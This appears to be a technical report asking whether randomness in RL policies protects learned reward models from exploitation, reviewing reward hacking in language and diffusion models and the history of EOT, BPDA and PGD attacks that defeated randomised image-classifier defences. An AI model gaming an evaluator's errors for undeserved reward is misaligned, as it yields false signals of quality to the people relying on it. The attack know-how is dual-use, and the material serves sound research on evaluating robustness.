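# Policy randomness as protection for learned rewards, and the lesson of expectation-over-transformation attacks

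## What would it mean for randomness to protect a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a numerical reward to guide it. The program's *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that takes the current state $s$ and produces an action $a$. For a walking robot, the action is a set of motor commands. For a language model it is the reply to a prompt, and for an image generator it is the picture. Often nobody can write the reward as a formula or measure it at every step of training, so engineers train a second network to estimate it and train the policy on the estimate. The estimate has errors, and the policy can learn to exploit them. Some policies choose their actions partly at random, and it is natural to hope that this limits the exploitation, because an error that inflates the estimated reward for only one exact action should be of little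 use to a policy that cannot repeat an action exactly.

### Critics, reward models and the true reward

In this report, an *evaluator* is any learned function that scores actions or outputs during training. One common evaluator is the *critic*, which estimates the return $Q(s,a)$, the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Engineers usually keep retraining the critic on data the policy gathers, so when the policy acts on an error, the new data may include evidence against it. Another evaluator is the *reward model*, which estimates how good an output is. Engineers usually fit it to human preferences and then freeze it, so its errors remain for the rest of training.

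Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe for language models. An initial model writes two replies, $a_1$ and $a_0$, to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability of preferring $a_1$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

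$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(s,a_1)-R(s,a_0))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model $R$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. All the comparisons use the initial model's replies, so they do little to constrain the rewards $R$ gives to replies that only a later policy would write.

The *true reward* is what the evaluator should estimate, either the return the policy would actually collect or the quality people would actually find in an output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the true reward as an unobserved utility and the learned reward as a surrogate for it, and places the difficulty in the regions that optimisation moves the policy towards. A reward model can be unreliable in those regions even if it predicts the existing labels well.

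Training itself is gradient ascent. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $f$ for the evaluator. The objective is the policy's average score,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[f(s,a)\big],$$

and each training step estimates the gradient of $J$ and moves $\theta$ a short way along it. The true reward appears nowhere in the formula. As long as $f$ and the true reward rise together, climbing $f$ improves the policy. Where they part, the climb continues on $f$ alone.

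### Exploitation and adversarial examples

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, give an example that anyone can judge by eye. The generator is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from Gaussian noise and removing it in steps. The evaluator is HPS v2.1, a reward model for pictures. Because it is differentiable, training can pass the gradient of its score back through the picture to the generator's weights. During training, the HPS score rose while the scores from other reward models fell and the pictures looked worse. *Exploitation* is a gain in the evaluator's score that comes from the evaluator's errors and brings no gain in true reward. Most papers call it reward hacking.

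The same thing happens with critics. An update that moves the policy towards highly rated actions also moves it towards overrated ones, so the critic tends to overestimate the chosen actions even if its errors cancel out over all actions. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for robot control, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter this bias (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*).

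Kim and Sim compare exploitation to an attack on an image classifier. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a direction chosen to do the most harm, so that a model which handled the original correctly now gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step method of making one. Hold the classifier's weights fixed, compute the gradient of its loss $L$ with respect to the pixels $x$, and shift every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

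$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

In one demonstration, shifting pixel values by the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave the picture, though the picture looked the same to a person.

The same calculation applies when the evaluator replaces the classifier and the action replaces the picture. It holds the evaluator's weights fixed, computes the gradient of the evaluator's score with respect to the action, and moves the action in the direction that increases the score. Policy training applies the chain rule once more, from the action back to $\theta$.

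Policy training resembles an adversarial attack but differs in three ways. An attacker works within a limit, usually on the size of the perturbation. Policy training has no limit unless someone adds one, such as the common penalty for drifting away from the initial model. It also reinforces whatever raises the score, including real improvements, while an attacker is looking only for a wrong answer. Finally, an attacker can tailor a perturbation to a single image, whereas a policy has to produce all its exploits with the same weights, whatever state it is in.

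Exploits also differ in how closely they resemble adversarial examples. According to *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), reward hacking in language models mostly works through meaningful text with superficial features that correlate with high scores. The paper contrasts this with attacks outside ordinary language, such as empty characters or malformed tokens that fool a model-based verifier. If a reward model overrates long answers, a policy can collect undeserved reward with any of countless long answers and does not have to produce one exact string.

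### Random policies and their gradients

A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, $a=\mu_\theta(s)$. A *stochastic policy* gives a probability distribution over actions and samples from it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening part of a tutorial on deep reinforcement learning, names two common kinds: categorical policies for a finite set of choices, such as the next word in a text, and diagonal Gaussian policies for continuous actions. A Gaussian policy adds independent noise to each component of a mean action:

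$$a=\mu_\theta(s)+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The *noise scale* $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the actions around their mean. Engineers may fix it or let the network output it along with the mean. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the policy becomes deterministic.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the distribution is: $\mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. For a one-dimensional Gaussian it equals $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so doubling the noise scale adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the mean. Haarnoja and colleagues maximize the expected sum of $r+\alpha\mathcal{H}$ over the steps of a run, where $r$ is the reward, $\alpha\mathcal{H}$ is the *entropy bonus*, and its weight $\alpha$ is the *temperature*. They point out that when the policy observes the full state, the policy with the highest expected return is deterministic. A learned noise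 scale will therefore tend to shrink unless something like the bonus prevents it.

Sampling complicates the gradient of $J$, because $\theta$ now shapes the distribution from which the actions come. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, derive the two estimators that matter here. The *pathwise gradient* draws the noise $\varepsilon$ first, writes the action as a function of $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$ as in the Gaussian formula above, and differentiates the evaluator through that function:

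$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla_a f(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta a\big]$$

It needs a differentiable evaluator and uses the evaluator's slope at each sampled action. The *score-function gradient*, which reinforcement learning knows as REINFORCE, never differentiates the evaluator. It weights the gradient of each sampled action's log-probability by the score that the action received:

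$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The score-function estimator works for discrete choices and for evaluators that return only a number, but its estimates are generally noisier. The "score" in its name is the statistical term for the gradient of the log-probability, not the evaluator's score. Where both methods apply, they estimate the same gradient.

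### Three things that "protect" can mean

The intuition tested here is that an exploit which needs a precise action should fail when the action is random. This assumes that evaluators' errors are narrow peaks. Ackermann and colleagues make the assumption explicit, arguing that reward hacking often means the policy has found a sharp maximum of the evaluator in the space of actions. Kim and Sim hypothesise much the same for images, where small changes produce large gains in score.

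In a toy example, the action is a single number, and the evaluator is correct except that it gives 10 undeserved points to any action between 1.99 and 2.01. A deterministic policy that outputs 2 collects all 10. A Gaussian policy with mean 2 and $\sigma=0.1$ lands in that range about 8% of the time, so it collects 0.8 undeserved points on average.

Errors need not be narrow, however. Goodfellow and colleagues trace adversarial examples to linear behaviour in many dimensions, where many tiny changes, each aligned with the model's weights, add up to a large change in the output. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the one-step attack moves a linear output by $\epsilon mn$. This kind of exploit does not depend on reaching a small region of inputs that noise would make hard to hit. Noise with mean zero has an average dot product of zero with the weights, so it leaves the average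 output unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues steer training towards flat maxima, but they say they do not show whether this avoids regions where the evaluator is flat and wrong.

Even for the narrow strip, whether randomness protects the reward depends on what protection means. If it means making the exploit *harder to find*, so that training takes longer to reach it or never does, randomness does the reverse in the toy case. For a deterministic policy at 1.8, the evaluator's slope gives no information about the strip. A Gaussian policy at 1.8 with $\sigma=0.1$ samples the strip about once in a hundred draws, and under a score-function update those samples move the mean towards 2.

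Randomness might also reduce the exploit's value to the policy, as in the fall from 10 points to 0.8. The exploit would then no longer be the best option under the objective if the policy could earn an average of 1 point through honest behavior, but it still would be if honest behavior earned only 0.5.

Finally, the exploit might *do less damage*, meaning that less true reward is lost, once the policy has learned it. Suppose actions in the strip break a robot's gripper. A policy that misses the strip 92% of the time will break fewer grippers than one that never misses, although it would be no safer if every action above 1.5 broke them. The damage also depends heavily on whether the noise stays on after training. Haarnoja and colleagues train with sampled actions but evaluate the finished policy using its mean action, so a policy whose mean had settled at 2 would then hit the strip every time.

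Randomness can also be in the evaluator instead of the policy's actions. Engineers can add noise to the evaluator's input, switch off some of its units at random, or draw one evaluator from several at each step. If the input noise has the same distribution as the action noise, a given mean action gets the same average score either way. But action noise changes what the robot does and may reduce the true reward, while noise inside the evaluator doesn't change the robot's movements, so it cannot by itself make the robot miss an exploit it has learned. Kim and Sim's remedy also changes the evaluator, but it uses the worst case instead of a random draw, so a picture's score becomes the lowest score of any picture within a small distance of it.

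The exploited generator was already random in one respect, since every picture starts from fresh Gaussian noise and training maximises the average score over that noise. But the trained network acts after this noise is drawn, so it can learn to put the same score-raising pattern into every picture, whatever the starting noise. In the Gaussian policy, the noise is added after the network's last step, so the network cannot adjust its output to the particular draw.

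Randomised image classifiers are the natural precedent, because researchers tried the same idea there against opponents who were trying to defeat it. A randomised classifier alters each image at random, or randomises part of its own network, in the hope that a perturbation tuned to one random draw will fail on the next. In *randomised smoothing*, which Kim and Sim take as their model, the classifier's answer is the class it predicts most often over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. The method needs no retraining and comes with a guarantee against sufficiently small perturbations. Both this setting and policy training have a fixed learned function, an optimiser that can compute its gradient, and noise between the two. For classifiers, the optimiser is an attacker, who can respond to the noise by following the gradient of the average output over the random draws, a method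 called expectation over transformation (EOT).

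## How did averaging over randomness defeat randomised image classifiers?

Expectation over transformation (EOT) was first used to make adversarial examples sturdier, and only later to attack defences. In the mid-2010s, a perturbed image file that fooled a classifier often stopped fooling it once the image was printed and photographed from a new angle or in different light. This suggested that real-world systems might be fairly safe. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) removed this fragility by building such changes into the attack.

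### An attack built for changing views

An ordinary targeted attack picks a wrong class $y^*$ and adjusts the picture $x'$ to raise the classifier's log-probability for $y^*$, while keeping $x'$ close to the original $x$. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues instead chose a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotation, rescaling, brightening and added Gaussian noise, and maximised the average over it:

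$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible changes. It measures the distance $d$ between the two transformed pictures in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equal to people.

To climb this objective, the attacker needs the gradient of an average over endlessly many transformations. Write $f(t(x))$ for the quantity inside the average and $p(t)$ for the probability density of the transformations. Since $p$ does not depend on the picture, the derivative can move inside the integral, provided $f$ is reasonably smooth:

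$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}f(t(x))=\nabla_x\!\int p(t)\,f(t(x))\,dt=\int p(t)\,\nabla_x f(t(x))\,dt=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\nabla_x f(t(x))$$

The gradient of the average is therefore the average of the gradients, and sampling can estimate it. The attacker draws $k$ transformations, differentiates through each of them and the classifier behind it, and takes the mean:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)),\qquad t_i\sim T$$

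This estimate is right on average for any $k$, and its random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The attacker takes a step along $\hat g$, then draws fresh transformations and repeats.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and showed each altered picture to the classifier under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time and the right class 0.9% of the time. For solid objects, the transformation was the rendering of a 3D model with random camera distance, rotation, lighting and background. Each step of the attack averaged over 40 renderings. The 200 textures made this way fooled the classifier on an average of 83.4% of views, though some did much worse. The team also 3D-printed a turtle and took 100 photographs of it. The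 classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in two.

An adversarial example generally needed a larger perturbation to survive rotation, translation and rescaling than to survive only a limited rotation.

### Why weak tests made random defences look strong

An attacker faces the same problem with a randomised classifier. The randomness now comes from the defence instead of the camera, but it still affects how the picture is classified, and the attacker can still sample from it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this to re-examine several newly published defences. They assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the network, its weights, the defence and the distribution of the random draws, but not which draw the classifier will make next.

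They introduced the term *obfuscated gradients* for a defence whose design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. Attacks that climb the gradient then fail, even though adversarial examples still exist and another method can find them. There are three kinds:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative.
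- *Stochastic gradients* change from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from long chains of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up.

EOT deals with stochastic gradients. For shattered gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner devised *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged when computing the prediction, but replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence returns an image close to the one it received, the approximation can be the identity function, which means the attacker ignores the step in the backward pass.

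Randomness can make a weak attack fail. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose a pixel's gradient varies between random draws with a Gaussian distribution, and its true average is 0.3 times the standard deviation. The sign from a single draw is then right about 62% of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 83%, and averaging 100 raises it to more than 99%. A tester who uses one draw and takes one step will therefore produce a poor perturbation, measure high accuracy and may credit the defence for that accuracy.

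The gradient from one random draw is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average gradient. An attacker who takes many small steps, with a fresh draw at each, is therefore also averaging over the randomness, but across steps. The tests that misled people took too few steps or used the same few draws throughout.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list checks for whether an attack is working properly. Multi-step attacks should do at least as well as single-step ones, and attacks with access to the gradient should do at least as well as those without it. Allowing larger perturbations should make an attack succeed more often, and with no limit on the perturbation it should always succeed. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably stuck and the measured robustness means little.

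### Three defences that relied on chance

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomises the network itself and needs no retraining. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) motivated it with a game-theoretic argument for randomising in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. At each layer, SAP draws units at random, with probability proportional to the size of their activation. It sets the undrawn units to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.

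Dhillon and colleagues had most of the ingredients of the attack that broke their defence, SAP, but they did not run a strong enough version of it. They wrote down the averaged gradient, estimated it by sampling, and used it in the one-step attack in most of their experiments. They also plotted the result of an iterative attack on one version of SAP, and remarked that such attacks take much more computation and are noisier than attacks on an ordinary network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's criticism that the original tests took only one step along the gradient is therefore not quite fair.

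The 2018 attack took many steps and averaged $k=10$ gradients at each. It also required fixing a numerical fault, since SAP's gradient involved division by numbers close to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy fell to 9% when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.015 of its range, and to 0% at 0.031, which is 8 levels out of 256. The EOT identity does not strictly cover SAP, because the pixels influence which units survive, so the distribution of the randomness depends on the input. The attack succeeded even though an average of ten backward passes leaves this influence out.

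*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) randomises the input image without changing the network. The defence enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then pads it with zeros at a random position to reach 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Combined with a network trained on adversarial examples, it scored 0.924 and came second of 107 entries in a 2017 competition for defences. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773.

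They did consider an attacker who accounts for the randomness. They wrote that the strongest attack would cover every pattern at once, but that this was "computationally impossible" and "may not even converge". Instead, they tested attacks optimised against 21 fixed patterns. The Inception-v3 network's lowest accuracy under any of these attacks was 32.8%.

Their own results contained a warning, because the 32.8% came from a one-step attack, while a strong iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner left accuracy at 62.9%. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, since the iterative attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works and so tends to stop just past the decision boundary. Still, the same iterative attack left an accuracy of only 0.6% on the 21 patterns it had been optimised against. It had overfitted to those patterns and was much less effective on new ones.

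Athalye, Carlini and Wagner instead drew new patterns at each step. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% with no pixel changed by more than 0.031, and the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen every time. They also used a stricter test, counting an attack as a success only if it fooled the classifier on 10 draws out of 10. A picture that fools the classifier on 90% of draws passes that test only 35% of the time, so their pictures must have worked on nearly every pattern.

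An attacker can estimate the average gradient from a random sample of patterns, so Xie and colleagues were wrong to suppose that an attacker must deal with the patterns one by one. The sample size needed for a good estimate depends on how much the gradient varies between patterns, and hardly at all on how many patterns there are. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. A perturbation that works on a decent random sample of patterns will probably work on most of the others.

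The third case mixed randomness with steps that block the gradient. In a paper at the same conference, Guo and colleagues proposed cleaning pictures before classification by cropping and rescaling them, reducing their colour depth, compressing them as JPEGs, deleting random pixels and filling them in smoothly, or rebuilding them from patches of clean pictures. The best of these methods kept accuracy above 60% in their tests, and they thought it particularly important that the attacker did not know the random draw. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT alone against random cropping and BPDA alone against colour reduction and JPEG compression. They combined EOT and BPDA against pixel deletion and patch rebuilding, which are both random and non-differentiable. Their attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered.

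The 2018 study covered nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness but had no mathematical certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two performed as claimed. Both trained the network on adversarial examples and used no randomness at prediction time. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031, where SAP had kept none.

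### How to test a defence that uses randomness

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into a testing procedure in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. When an attack on a randomised defence fails, either the randomness is stopping it or the attack itself is faulty, and the tester cannot tell which from the accuracy figure alone. The tester should therefore first draw one random value, use it throughout, and attack the resulting deterministic classifier. If this attack fails, it is probably faulty and needs repair. Once it works, the tester restores the randomness little by little and checks that the success rate begins to fall. In the full test, the attacker averages over several draws at each step.

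They add that a huge space of random choices does not necessarily make the attacker's job correspondingly hard, since a perturbation that works on a moderate number of draws often works on the rest. They also warn about a common check, which is to run attacks that use only the classifier's outputs and not its gradient. These attacks are a good way to catch obfuscated gradients in ordinary models, but in 2019 they did badly against randomised ones, so their failure was weak evidence that a randomised defence was sound.

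Randomness does make attacks harder. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, used EOT and BPDA to defeat three randomised defences, including random cropping and rescaling. The more randomness a defence used, the more steps or the larger the perturbation the attack needed. They conclude that a randomised classifier may be safe enough where the attacker has to work in real time or can make only very small changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner don't count extra computing time as robustness. They write that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second. Their position makes sense when the attacker has plenty of time to prepare. The need for larger perturbations is harder to dismiss, because robustness is usually defined against perturbations up to a set size.

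### Randomised purification since 2022

The dispute has since moved to a more elaborate defence, *diffusion-based purification*, whose best-known version is DiffPure (2022). This defence adds Gaussian noise to the input image, in the hope of masking the adversarial perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model before passing the image to a classifier. Both the noising and the denoising can be random.

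This defence is hard to test. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: gradients that vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, the memory needed to store those steps, and the large randomness of the output. EOT addresses only the randomness. To save memory, early testers approximated the gradient with either BPDA or the *adjoint method*, which reconstructs the gradient with a numerical solver instead of storing every step.

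Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested whether these approximations were good enough. They attacked purifiers on CIFAR-10 with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many small steps up the gradient and pulls the picture back inside the permitted range after each one. They ran 200 steps, averaged over 20 random draws at each, and limited the change to 8/255 per pixel, almost the same as the 0.031 used in 2018. They differentiated through the whole defence where memory allowed, and otherwise through a *surrogate* that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The table compares accuracy under BPDA with accuracy under these more direct gradients.

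| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under more direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |

With the adjoint method, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38%. Lee and Kim used PGD with EOT for both this figure and the 46.84%, so the drop of more than 27 points came from a better gradient, not more averaging. Averaging removes only random error. If every sampled gradient has the same systematic error, their mean has it too, however many are averaged.

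They also found that DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that researchers commonly use to test defences, but 46.84% under PGD with EOT. Testing with AutoAttack alone would therefore have overrated the defence.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA does so badly here. Blurring and JPEG compression return nearly the same picture, so the identity function approximates them reasonably well. A diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to a clean picture, so the identity function approximates its gradient poorly.

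Later work broadly agrees with the lower figures. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients and averaged them over random draws. To save memory, it used *checkpointing*, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest. DiffPure and GDMP again did worse than first claimed. *ADBM* (2024) also criticises the surrogate method for not yielding the full gradient, and gives robust accuracies between 42% and 49% at the same limit, depending on how much noise the purifier adds. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another independent estimate of 45.83%.

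So purification did not collapse under this attack as SAP and random resizing had. But its remaining accuracy is about the same as the 47% that an adversarially trained classifier kept in the 2018 study without any randomness at prediction time. The comparison is loose because the networks and attacks differ. The diffusion model is also meant to remove the perturbation, so the accuracy figures alone do not show how much of the protection comes from randomness.

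*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* calls the proper treatment of randomness in these tests a matter of debate, and in *Keep It Real* (2025) the choice of measure roughly halved the reported accuracy. In an earlier attack on a purifier, the gradients had carried no usable signal. A second attack, on a weaker version with nine diffusion steps, succeeded but took two days on two high-end processors. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, but a worst-case estimate put it at 14.1%. A random purifier sometimes spoils a picture that it would otherwise have handled correctly, so counting any failure gives a lower accuracy than averaging. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) settles the question by defining the defence as the deterministic classifier that would result from averaging over infinitely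 many purification runs. It also supplies a more memory-efficient way to compute exact gradients for attacking that classifier.

Testing has improved in 2026, but unevenly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its new purifier with 200 steps of PGD, 20 draws per step and exact gradients. It also cites several studies that find AutoAttack too weak for diffusion defences. *NADD* (2026) also averages over 20 draws and acknowledges that adjoint gradients are inexact. *PurSAMERE* (2026), by contrast, tests its purifier with BPDA and reports an average accuracy of 66.23% across three kinds of perturbation limit. Given what happened to GDMP, that figure deserves caution until someone repeats the test with full gradients.

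DiffBreak, a 2025 attack, does even more damage with a different kind of perturbation. It makes smooth, low-frequency changes that resemble the natural variation in pictures, which a denoiser is unlikely to remove. It limits the overall change by a perceptual measure instead of capping the change to each pixel, so its results do not refute claims about the 8/255 limit. *TARO* (2026) ran it with 20 draws per step against a version of DiffPure and a purifier that denoises in a single step, and the accuracy of both fell to 0.0%. *TARO*'s own purifier did substantially better, but its designers ran that test themselves, and they tried the direct attack on only 64 pictures because it requires so much computation.

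## What does randomisation still offer once the attacker averages over it?

Randomisation still offers *unpredictability*, because an attacker who averages over a classifier's randomness must commit to a picture before the classifier makes its random draw. Averaging finds the perturbation that works most often, but if no perturbation works on every draw, some attacks will fail.

Many randomised classifiers also benefit from averaging their predictions over many noisy copies of a picture. The combined classifier may have fewer adversarial examples than the network inside it. Averaging needs no secrecy, because with enough copies the answer is almost the same whatever the noise. Most of the benefit that researchers have measured in random defences does not come from unpredictability, although the theoretical case for them rests mostly on it.

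### How a coin toss can beat either classifier

Suppose a defender has one picture to protect and two classifiers to choose from. One small change to the picture fools the first classifier, a different change fools the second, and no permitted change fools both. The attacker always wins if the defender always uses the same classifier, but wins at most half the time if the defender chooses by a fair coin toss after the attacker has committed to a change. Expectation over transformation (EOT) cannot improve on this, since one half is the highest average success rate any permitted change can achieve.

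*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a whole data set. Half the data lie at 0 on a line and have the label −1. The rest have the label +1, with a quarter of the data at −1 and a quarter at +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. Classifier $f_1$ outputs +1 only to the left of −½, and $f_2$ only to the right of ½.

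Without an attack, each classifier gets one of the outer groups wrong, an error rate of ¼. The best attack raises each classifier's error rate, then called its *adversarial risk*, to 1. Against $f_1$, for instance, the attacker swaps the points at 0 and −1 and leaves those at +1 alone, because $f_1$ already gets them wrong.

Now let the defender toss a coin for each prediction. The outer points are still lost, because moving them to 0 fools both classifiers. But a point at 0 can go left, which fools $f_1$, or right, which fools $f_2$, so the attack on it works only half the time. The adversarial risk falls to

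$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34.$$

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, derive an exact formula for this gain. They define the *matching penny gap* of a data point, after the game in which each player hides a choice of heads or tails. Add up the probabilities of all the classifiers that the attacker could fool at that point with some perturbation, then subtract the largest total probability that a single perturbation can fool. Write $R$ for adversarial risk, $\mu$ for the distribution over classifiers $h$, and $\pi$ for the gap:

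$$R(\text{mixture})=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}[R(h)]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\pi(x,y)]$$

In the example, the gap is $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$ for the points at 0 and zero for the others, so the average gap is ¼ and the risk falls from 1 to ¾. The formula also implies that a mixture is never worse than the average of its members, but that it beats its best member only when the average gap is larger than the difference between the average member's risk and the best member's.

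Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization Matters*, prove more generally that any deterministic classifier has a strictly higher worst-case risk than a mixture that mostly uses that classifier and sometimes uses a second one. The second classifier is the one that does best on data altered by the best attack on the first.

The theorem assumes two classes and a deterministic attacker who knows the mixing probabilities but not which classifier is drawn. The attacker's score is the error rate minus a penalty, which depends either on the share of points moved or on the average distance moved, and "risk" in the theorem means this score. Pinot and colleagues added the penalty because if the attacker can move every point without penalty, the defender may be unable to improve. They give an example where the ordinary optimal classifier is already the best reply to the attack.

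Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. In their example, the attacker can toss a coin to decide whether to move each point at 0 left or right. Neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, which makes the pair a *mixed Nash equilibrium*. They prove that approximate equilibria exist whenever the loss is bounded, never negative and *upper semi-continuous*, a technical condition on how it may jump. For a finite set of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists. The theorem does not establish how much the defender gains by randomising, and they note that if the classes are far enough apart, some deterministic classifier is optimal.

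The measured gains are less impressive than the theory. Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks for CIFAR-10, using one for 80% of predictions and the other for 20%. Under an attack that computed the exact average over the two networks, the mixture's accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. But *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) argues that such gains give a false sense of security because PGD-based attacks are poorly suited to these mixtures, and it proposes a better-suited attack. Meunier and colleagues' own mixtures improved on adversarial training by only a little over 1%, and training two networks took about four times as long as training one.

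### One classifier that does as well as the mixture

The coin toss in Meunier and colleagues' example beats both $f_1$ and $f_2$, but not every deterministic classifier. A classifier that always answers −1 correctly classifies every point at 0, wherever the attacker moves it, and misclassifies the rest, so its adversarial risk is ½, compared with ¾ for the coin toss.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is at least as low. The proof uses deterministic classifiers that answer +1 whenever $q(x)>t$, where $q(x)$ is the probability that the randomised classifier answers +1 and $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

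For a point with the label +1, the attacker pushes $q$ down to the lowest reachable value, $q_{\min}$, and the randomised classifier is wrong with probability $1-q_{\min}$. The replacement is wrong only if $q_{\min}\le t$, which also has probability $1-q_{\min}$ when $t$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for the label −1. The randomised classifier's risk is therefore the average risk of all the threshold classifiers, so at least one of them does at least as well as the randomised classifier. In the example, thresholds below ½ give a risk of 1 and the others give ½, which average to ¾.

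The result from Pinot and colleagues seems to contradict this because they penalise the attacker for moving a point. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 and a successful attack is worth 1. An attack that is certain to work has a net gain of 0.7, but one that works half the time has a net gain of only 0.2. Replacing the coin toss with a threshold drawn at random would give the attacker 0.7 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.35. Randomness therefore discourages an attacker who is penalised for each attempt, and the threshold argument no longer holds. The argument does hold when the only constraint is a limit on the size of the perturbation, which is how researchers usually test image classifiers.

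The defender may also be unable to train the deterministic classifier that would replace the random one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a data set of four points on which the best linear classifier has an adversarial risk of ⅓, while a coin toss between two linear classifiers has a risk of ¼. Some deterministic classifier must do at least as well as the coin toss, but it is not linear. For a random choice among several networks, the replacement is a weighted vote of the same networks, which is easy to build. For a classifier that adds noise to its input, the replacement is a slightly generalised form of randomised smoothing. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to remove the randomness from noise-adding classifiers without losing their performance.

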